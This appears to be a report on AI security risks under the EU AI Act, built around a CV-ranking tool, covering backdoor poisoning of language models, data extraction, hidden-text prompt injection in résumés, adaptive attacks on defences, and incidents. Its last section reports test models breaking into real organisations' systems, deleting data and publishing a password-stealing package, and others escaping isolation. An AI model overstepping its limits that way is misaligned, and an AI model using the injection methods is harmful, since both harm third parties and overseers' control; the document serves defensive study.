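Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a is the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task, and c is the resistance to linking it to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%, if there are no clean examples. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L rises to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the near match with the measured 72% is not separate evidence for the theory.

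The effect was smaller for a harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an AI cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grader. Training on these examples alone produced misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were normal, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed.

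These findings are consistent with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning data always included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. Their poisoned examples already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. The software company could miss a poisoned batch if it checks data one batch at a time. It could fine-tune a trial model on a suspicious batch, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding the batch to the other applications. The evidence so far comes from two small language models and one small image classifier, all tested with poison the researchers made themselves. Most of the language experiments adjusted only a small set of added weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights of one model, the backdoor usually appeared and then faded as training continued.

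An attacker can also poison a model before the provider receives it. NIST uses "model poisoning" more broadly than the AI Act, for any direct manipulation of a model. Further training on clean data removes many simple backdoors. In distillation, a common form of such training, a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. If the clean data never contain the backdoor's trigger, the new model is never trained on the old one's response to it.

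Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, got around this by using a trigger pattern that many ordinary images already contain. They changed only the labels of some images with that pattern. Clean images carried the faulty behaviour into the new model, and the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time after distillation. This work concerned image models, but for models in general, Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which backdoors survived a later user's fine-tuning or additional safety training. The software company therefore can't assume that its 20,000 applications would clean a tampered language model.

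### Stealing training data and models

An attacker can also use a model to learn about its training data. Membership inference tests whether that data contained a particular record. It works because training specifically reduces the model's error on the training examples, so the model usually predicts them better than similar examples it was not trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the error is below a threshold.

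Suppose the fine-tuned ranking model has an average error of 1.5 per token on the applications it was trained on and 2.0 on others. An attacker who has a copy of someone's old application and measures an error of 1.3 would guess that it was in the broker's files. That guess may be wrong, since an application full of stock phrases is easy to predict even if the model was not trained on it. More careful attackers train several models of their own, some with the application and some without, and check which group the ranking model resembles.

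The attacker needs the record itself and, for the simple version of the attack, the probabilities the model computes. Some variants use only the final output instead of these probabilities, and the ranking tool shows users only a score and a few reasons. The information gained can still matter because an employer might learn that an employee had been applying for jobs elsewhere.

Training-data extraction recovers text the attacker doesn't have. Language models memorise some passages word for word. If an attacker supplies the beginning of such a passage, the model may continue it, because training made the original continuation the most probable one. The attacker can generate many continuations and use membership inference to pick out those that probably came from the training data. Someone who knew the opening lines of a former colleague's application might obtain the rest, including a phone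 number.

Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks have revealed email addresses at rates above 8% for some models, though the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. Extraction works better when the attacker already knows more. In one case, researchers used a single sentence to recover further fragments of *New York Times* articles step by step. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data. These results are older than those on poisoning, and the rates may differ for models of late 2026.

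Attackers can also extract the provider's own instructions. For some combinations of model and data, a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the developers' hidden instructions. A rival could use these to learn how the ranking tool weighs experience against education, and an applicant could use the same information to write a more successful CV.

In model copying, also called model extraction, an attacker tries to copy a model's weights or the behaviour they produce. A customer who sees exact scores from the linear model above can recover all 1,000 weights and the constant b with 1,001 queries. An input in which every feature is zero returns b. An input in which one feature is 1 and the rest are zero returns that feature's weight plus b, so subtracting b gives the weight.

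Nobody can copy a large language model this way, and in general researchers consider exact extraction impossible. But Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to work out the internal width of some commercial language models and essentially the weights of one layer. A thief may not need the weights. A competitor could submit thousands of CVs to the ranking tool and train its own model on the scores, which would save it the cost of paying recruiters to judge the CVs. An applicant with such a copy could look for adversarial examples in private and send the employer only the one that worked.

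### Prompt injection

The attacker in a prompt injection may be the user. In a jailbreak, for example, the user gets around a model's restrictions, perhaps by making a request in a form that the model's safety training didn't cover. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* counts jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter under the Act. Indirect prompt injection is a bigger problem for the ranking tool, because the attacker is an outsider who only has to supply a document.

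The software company's instructions, the vacancy and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The provider can put labels around the CV, but the labels are tokens too. Developers can train the model to give priority to the provider's instructions, which makes it more likely to follow them but does not guarantee that it will.

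Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name, and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so David C thinks programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

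White text on a white background reaches the model because the document converter extracts characters regardless of colour. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gives examples based on real PDFs. Some applicants hid a recommendation of themselves or an instruction to ignore earlier information. Others hid a copy of the job requirements or a professional certificate.

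*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well such text works. It compared "descriptive" injections, which make claims about the candidate, with "instructive" ones, which tell the model what to do. The table gives the success rate and the average number of places gained when a single candidate used an injection.

| Candidate | Model | Descriptive | Instructive |
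|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to all the others | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2%, 4.2 places | 85.4%, 4.1 places |
| Equal to all the others | GPT-4o-mini | 7.4%, 0.6 places | 59.7%, 2.4 places |
| Strong, in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2%, 1.5 places | 79.0%, 2.0 places |
| Strong, in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 13.6%, 0.1 places | 49.0%, 1.0 places |
| Weak, in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.0%, 3.0 places | 93.2%, 6.5 places |
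| Weak, in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 6.8%, no gain | 45.6%, 2.6 places |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, weak candidates gained most from instructions, plausibly because a claim is weighed against the other candidates' real merits and an instruction isn't. Strong candidates gained less, probably because they were already near the top. Results also differed greatly between models, and the software company can choose a model but can't repair it. Neither of these two models is among the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a tool built today would behave.

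Applicants already use the technique. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises a study of about 200,000 résumés that found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, more than in the preceding period. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 30 independent applicants for a vacancy had used an injection would be about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). An employer with 10,000 applicants should expect around 100 résumés with injections.

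The same study found that false qualifications can work more reliably than instructions. Many screening tools first sort a CV into fields such as education and certificates, and then score the fields. An instruction may fit no field and be dropped, while an invented certificate goes into the certificates field and is scored. This makes it hard to separate attacking a model from lying, since a program without AI would also accept a false certificate. But when the text is hidden, a recruiter who reads the CV never sees the claim and so has no reason to check it.

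Other experiments that *ResumeShield* cites found that self-promotional injections help when they are rare and candidates are about equally good, but that the advantage collapses once many candidates use them. This does not help the employer, because the ranking then depends partly on whose hidden text influences the system most.

### When the system is an agent

If the ranking tool only produces a list, a successful injection gives the employer a bad list. An agent can do more damage because software carries out the requests its model writes. If the model requests a search of the mailbox, for example, the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. A hidden instruction in a CV can therefore influence a series of actions, and each email the agent opens may contain more instructions from an outsider.

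If the agent has access to the employer's mailbox, an applicant's hidden text could lead it to look up what the employer has offered other candidates and send the figures to the applicant. The applicant doesn't need a password because the agent uses its own access, so the mail server records an authorised account doing something it has permission to do.

Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy because an attacker tricks it into using authority the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that a provider should assume an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. On that assumption, the employer would be giving every applicant potential access to its mailbox.

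Injections can also attack availability, for instance by making the model perform a long, pointless task before it answers. They can spread between systems as well. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an AI assistant to send similar emails to everyone in its user's address book. If the recipients' assistants read incoming mail automatically, the instruction can pass from one company to the next before anyone opens a message.

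## Why are defences for AI systems hard to build and test?

Shortly before the AI Act became law, Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations*, identified three obstacles to meeting its cybersecurity requirement: the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, the assessment of risks specific to AI, and the development of systems that are secure by design, with protection built in from the start. They also found no established security practices tailored to AI. Later research supports their findings on complexity and risk assessment. Secure design has advanced further, although the designs that protect best tend to make a system less useful.

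### Repairing a trained model

A maintainer who finds a bug in the gateway library can rewrite the faulty lines, run the library's tests and publish a new version. When a language model obeys hidden text in a CV, there are no faulty lines to rewrite. Its developer has to change the model's weights by training it further on examples in which it ignores such text, and this may not work for wording the examples don't contain.

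Further training also changes weights that the model uses for other things. Even in a simple linear model, halving a weight that attackers exploit changes the score of every honest input with that feature. In a large network, the same weights affect many behaviours, so the developer has to retest the whole model and not just the repaired behaviour. The software company would have to check again that its tool ranks accurately and treats men and women alike.

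Training a new model from scratch takes far more computation. If the model company trained its 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the usual estimate is 6 × 10^24 operations, about 500,000 times as many as in the software company's fine-tuning. The software company couldn't do this itself, so it can only wait for a better version or switch to another model. Even retraining removes a poisoned behaviour only if the developer knows which data to leave out. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

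### Adversarial training and its effect on accuracy

A developer can try to prevent adversarial examples during training. In adversarial training, the program first looks for the small change to each input that raises the model's error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered input. Ordinary training tries to make the average of the error L(w, x) small, where w stands for the weights and x for an input. Adversarial training does the same for the average of

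max L(w, x + d), over all changes d no larger than ε

The weights keep changing, so the program has to repeat the search for d throughout training, which multiplies the cost.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, called adversarial training the most successful defence of its kind, but pointed out that it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will withstand attack. A developer can only report that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change to the input.

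Defending a model may also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate under attack tended to be less accurate otherwise. A made-up example, close to one of theirs, shows how this can happen. A model has to tell type A inputs from type B. One feature, which the attacker can't alter, indicates the right answer 95% of the time. Another 1,000 weak features average 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, but each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of these weak features has a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, so its sign gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time.

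An attacker who can change every faint feature by 0.2 can make an A's faint features look exactly like a B's. A model that relies on the faint features is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while one that relies on the sturdy feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. No training method can produce a model that is both 99.9% accurate without an attack and protected against one.

The conflict disappears if the two types are far enough apart. If every A differs from every B by more than twice what the attacker can change, a model that matches each altered input to the nearest original never errs. Any loss of accuracy would then come from too little data or poor training methods, and more data or better methods could remove it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether real data are this far apart. Photographs of cats and dogs may well be, but CVs probably aren't, because a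 shortlisted applicant's CV may differ from a rejected applicant's by a few words, and recruiters may disagree about both. The software company will therefore probably lose some accuracy by making its model robust.

### Randomised smoothing

For a linear model, anyone can calculate how large a change it takes to alter a decision. The size of a change here means its L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. No change shorter than

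|score| / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

can alter the decision. With a score of 3 and 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, this distance is 3/3.16 ≈ 0.95. An attack that moves every feature by 0.05 has a length of 1.58, so it can succeed.

Nobody has a practical way to calculate this distance for a large neural network. Randomised smoothing gets around the problem by building a new classifier out of the network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, has the network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels and the winning one has a probability of at least p. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change to the image shorter than

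R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability p. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.32.

The formula holds because changing the image shifts all the noisy copies equally, leaving the shape of their distribution unchanged. Cohen and colleagues proved that a network is most vulnerable to a change of length r when it separates the labels along a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. For that network, the winning label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. In the example, a change of length 0.2 can lower the probability from 90% to 68% at worst. The probability stays above one half, so the label still wins, as long as r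 is less than R.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a classifier with σ = 0.25 was right 67% of the time, and 49% of its answers were both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5. Raising σ to 1 to certify a radius of 3 lowered these figures to 44% and 12%. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds. Because the program estimates p from a sample, each certificate also has a chance of up to 0.1% of being wrong.

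Computing an answer without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this, since some changes inside the certified radius bring the vote so close to a tie that the program often gives no answer.

The guarantee covers only small changes. With a radius of 0.32, it holds if an attacker changes one pixel value by about 82 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 values by 8 steps each. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a length of 1.5, nearly five times the radius. A certificate also guarantees only that small changes won't alter the answer, not that the answer is correct. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes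 attempts to certify regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about smoothing. None of these methods would help protect the ranking tool much, because an instruction hidden in a CV isn't a small numerical change.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test defences for language models without proving that they work. They often run a fixed list of known attacks and report how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

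One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and another marks which text the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on known attacks, was also vulnerable: adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. People were better attackers than the automated methods. In a subset of scenarios from a competition with more than 500 participants, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

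Fixed tests mislead partly because developers build defences using known attacks, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks. Fixed tests also tend to leave out repeated attempts. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 320 tries has a 96% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99³²⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure should have an even higher chance.

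Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in some tests, information about the defence. Their percentages therefore show that these defences can fail, but do not measure how often they would fail in ordinary use. A job applicant normally sends one CV and never sees the score, although a determined applicant could practise on a similar tool.

The models in those tests are now old, and newer ones do better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition. The Google DeepMind team then built a harder test of 100 invented scenarios, in which AI attackers had up to 320 attempts to make a model call one tool unrelated to its task. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in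 which the model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
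| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

A provider that tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score, but the strongest attacker got through in a third of the scenarios. The result depends on the tester's skill as well as on the system, which is the difficulty with risk assessment that Hamon and colleagues identified. The differences between models also support their point about diversity. The software company can't assume that a result for one model holds for its replacement, even if the new model is generally more capable.

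The test is harsh in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and the unwanted tool calls were mostly harmless, so a model that made one might still refuse a dangerous one. The researchers also invented their scenarios. In *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2022) had urged researchers to study more realistic cases with a clear link to security practice, and their criticism still applies to much of the evidence.

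### Limiting the damage outside the model

Because even the best model can fail, Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. A provider can put some in the surrounding software, where they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. They matter most if the ranking tool is an agent with access to the employer's mailbox.

Filters, usually small models that check text before the agent reads it, are the easiest layer to add. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on several models with an adaptive attacker that was told only whether its attempts worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded, compared with 4.6% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Nasr and colleagues had earlier reached 71% against the same filter with an attacker that also had access to its confidence scores.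 An employer who reads a success rate in a provider's instructions therefore needs to know what kind of attacker produced it.

PIGuard and a similar filter also removed harmless text that agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks. An attacker can look for text that passes several filters at once, so two filters that each miss 10% of attacks may together miss more than the 1% expected if they failed independently. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters too, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

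Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for the current task. If a recruiter asks for a ranking, the agent can read the CVs but can't send email, so a hidden instruction to send one has no effect. Ma and colleagues tested two defences that restrict an agent's tools this way. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 7.7% with Progent and 6.4% with DRIFT. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by at most 7 percentage points with Progent. With DRIFT, it fell by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. Restrictions can block ordinary tasks when the agent needs a permission that nobody foresaw.

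A provider can also separate trusted from untrusted data by tracking where each piece of information came from. The agent's software could, for example, refuse to send an invitation to any address that appears only in the text of a CV. CaMeL, which works on this principle, was the most effective defence overall in *AutoDojo*, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five main models. ROPE, which also tracks where information came from, lowered it by at most 7 points, though some of the researchers who tested ROPE had also designed it. Both protect an agent only if someone has written the right rules about which information may go where.

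Separating trusted from untrusted data protects an AI system's actions better than its judgements. The ranking tool has to base its score on an untrusted CV, so no rule about where data comes from can stop a false claim in the CV from raising the score. The software company can only limit the effect, for instance by scoring each CV separately so that one applicant's text can't lower another's score.

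An attack's success also depends on how the user words the request. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". For the two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds. A provider could therefore offer recruiters a few preset commands instead of an open text box, though this would make the product less flexible.

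These results are encouraging, but the attacker in *AutoDojo* didn't know which defence it faced. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a tougher test, in which the attacker knows the rules that restrict the agent. It leaves open whether defences that control actions would withstand such an attacker or fail as the earlier ones did.

The same test counts how often a defence asks the user for approval, since each request takes up a person's time. If the recruitment agent carries out 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes 100 minutes a day. Recruiters under that pressure may start approving actions without reading them, which would make the safeguard ineffective. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, and to show the recruiter the recipient and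 the full text.

### What organisations do in practice

Surveys suggest that many organisations have only recently started checking the security of AI, or haven't started. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations assess AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 40% assess them periodically, and 24% do so once. AB magazine reports that the survey covered 804 senior executives, academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries, who probably pay more attention to security than most.

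Ordinary companies do worse. The UK's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of these had practices to manage its cyber risks. That share is low partly because some of these businesses were still only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet. But small businesses were also neglecting more basic work, as the share that had carried out any cybersecurity risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year.

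Both surveys cover organisations in general, but a company that sells an AI system needs more expertise than its customers do. Neither survey shows how many providers have that expertise or what it costs them. The World Economic Forum reports that 54% of organisations see a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security work, which is different from securing AI systems.

Smaller studies are closer to the provider's situation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that developers often lack clear, practical guidance on defences, and proposes a shared collection of tools and teaching materials. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports a trial of three methods for listing the ways an attacker could harm a system that uses generative AI. Seven developers at a small or medium-sized company judged, among other things,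 whether each method found threats they would have missed and gave them clear steps to take. The software company in the example will need such a method for the risk assessment under Article 9, but in mid-2026 researchers were still testing such methods on one team at a time.

In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some practitioners felt that security was falling behind the technology. One thought the current format of international ISO standards was insufficient for evaluating AI systems because the standards don't assess anything in a mathematically proven way. Another couldn't verify the security of outside suppliers, so couldn't assure clients that their own AI systems were secure.

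## How fast do the threats change, and why?

Attackers can start exploiting a newly published flaw in AI software within two days, which is faster than many companies install updates. Attackers also now have AI tools, providers keep giving their systems new abilities, and some AI models have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack.

### From disclosure to attack

A flaw in LiteLLM, a real gateway of the kind the ranking tool uses, has an unusually exact timeline. LiteLLM can run as a server that keeps a company's access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model companies in a database. Each request to the server carries a separate key, which the server looks up before letting the request through. Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-42208*, written for the security company Sysdig, that the faulty versions pasted the text of this key straight into a database query. This allowed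 ordinary SQL injection, since the database would run whatever followed a quotation mark in a false key. The attacker needed no valid key, because the injection happened during the key check.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the date of the corrected version, and Clark gives the other times, all in UTC.

| April 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 19 | The maintainers release a corrected version |
| Monday 20, 21:14 | They publish a warning on the project's own page |
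| Friday 24, 16:17 | GitHub's global database lists the warning, and automatic alert services can pick it up |
| Sunday 26, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attack |

The last two events were 36 hours apart, over a weekend. A company in Brussels that read its alerts at nine on Monday morning would have been more than a day late, while one that followed the project's own page would have had five days to act. Other attackers may have been faster, since Sysdig could record only the attacks visible to it.

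This attacker's first requests went straight to the three tables holding the most valuable secrets. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with the exact capitalisation LiteLLM uses. Clark infers that the attacker had read the published database layout or had help from a language model. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, so no theft has been confirmed.

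One case can't show how fast attackers generally are. Clark considers 36 hours consistent with a wider collapse in the time attackers need, and adds that attackers exploited a recent flaw in another program, marimo, even sooner. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. As for defenders, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the company Black Duck's estimate that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries contain a high-risk or critical vulnerability. That figure doesn't measure how quickly companies install fixes, but it would be surprising if most of these companies did so within two days.

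A rough calculation shows how the two speeds interact. Suppose a company installs updates every T days, a warning can arrive at any point in that cycle, and the first attack comes E days after the warning. If T is longer than E, the average time during which attackers can exploit the flaw is

(T − E)² / 2T days

With E at 1.5 days, exposure is 13.5 days for monthly updates, 2.2 days for weekly updates and zero for daily updates. If attackers cut their time to 12 hours, exposure rises to 14.5 days, 3.0 days and 3 hours. Faster attackers therefore make little difference to a company that updates monthly, because it was already late, and switching to weekly updates would help it far more.

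The calculation assumes that a fix exists, as one did for LiteLLM, but there may be no fix for a language model that follows instructions in hidden text.

### What AI adds to an attack

A warning about a flaw tells attackers roughly where to look. If the software is open source, they can also compare the corrected code with the faulty code. This comparison used to take a skilled person some time, but language models are good at it. Clark concludes that the warning and the public database layout were enough for the LiteLLM attacker, who did not need to wait for anyone to publish a working demonstration. The Commission cites UK AI Security Institute research estimating that the length of hacking tasks the most advanced models can complete alone in controlled tests has been doubling in months rather than years.

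Evidence from real attacks is thinner because victims usually see what an attacker did but not which tools the attacker used. In a newspaper column, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) mentions a case that Google made public in September, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. In August, ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware and Stealing Data* (2026) warned of nearly 800 malicious packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. The packages' makers reportedly used AI to write the descriptions, a modest use that saves time.

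AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes four attacks on npm packages to one group, with medium confidence. MeriTalk dates the findings to 29 July 2026. The group tampered with a little-used package called typo-crypto in March 2025, probably as a rehearsal. It then compromised debug and chalk in September 2025 and axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week, in March 2026. In these last three cases, it deceived a trusted maintainer and published a malicious update. According to Wiz, a security company that Amazon cites, the debug and chalk updates affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

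Those two hours complicate the advice to update quickly. Updating late put companies in danger with LiteLLM, but with debug and chalk the danger came from automatically fetching the newest version.

Amazon does not report that the group used AI in any of these four attacks, but it describes how attackers in general use it. They can now wrap a backdoor in thousands of lines of tidy, well-documented code and make every copy different, so that a scanner looking for known fragments finds nothing. Some register package names that an AI coding assistant invented, then wait for a programmer to follow the assistant's advice. Amazon also expects attackers to put hidden instructions in their packages to persuade AI reviewers that the code is safe. This would be the same problem that CVs pose for the ranking tool, but in the software meant to protect that tool.

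### New abilities and the Binance theft

A provider can also change the threats to its own system by adding features. The simplest version of the ranking tool reads CVs and produces a score, so there is one route from an outsider's text to an action. If the provider also lets it read email and web pages, send messages, book interviews and edit applicants' records, there are three types of outside text and four types of action. The provider then has twelve combinations to test, and each new type of input or action adds more.

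The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved one of the exchange's own AI tools. The attack began in June, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the exchange's incident report. An engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews for an invented company, they sent him a coding test containing malware.

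On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the private keys to its wallets had leaked. The attackers apparently got the system to approve the withdrawals. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

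People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as telling Yahoo Finance that AI is making hacking "so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. According to Segal, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused passwords and an overly broad permission did not require AI.

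Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better, though both men have something at stake. Zhao benefits if the cause is a technology that threatens everyone, and Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. The attackers may also have used AI for a step that doesn't require it. Lee thinks they probably used AI tools but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed it.

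The internal tool was probably not essential either. By then the attackers had spent more than four months on the operation and already controlled an engineer's computer, so they might well have reached the other two developers some other way. But Binance created an extra route for them by building the tool. A provider that assesses its agent only against attackers without an employee's access would miss this kind of attack, in which the attacker gives instructions through an employee's computer.

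### Models that break in by themselves

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. It later found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's September assessment covers all four, but the fourth only briefly.

In the tests, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the safeguards against hacking included in the released versions, which is normal for such tests. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like the fictional one's, copied its user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it recognised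 that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. This model had read that one of the fictional company's employees regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It planned to register the name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and publish a package there that would collect passwords from any computer that installed it. Most of its roughly 1,900 actions were attempts to get an account. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, and eventually used a disposable email address. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One company's system still leaked credentials, and the model used these to enter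 that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was part of the simulation. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of individual actions without the rest of the record, and they judged 79% of those results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real changed what the model wrote but did not significantly change what it did. Telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

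In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the task's limits made the model stop 90% of the time when it came last in the model's input, but only 40% of the time when three more turns of the model's own work followed it. If the recruitment agent may contact only applicants, the provider should enforce that rule in the software that sends the emails rather than rely on stating it once at the start of a long task.

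McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, that these incidents are mainly failures of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation can fail. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment, and a test agent reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The containment argument also fits less well with an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

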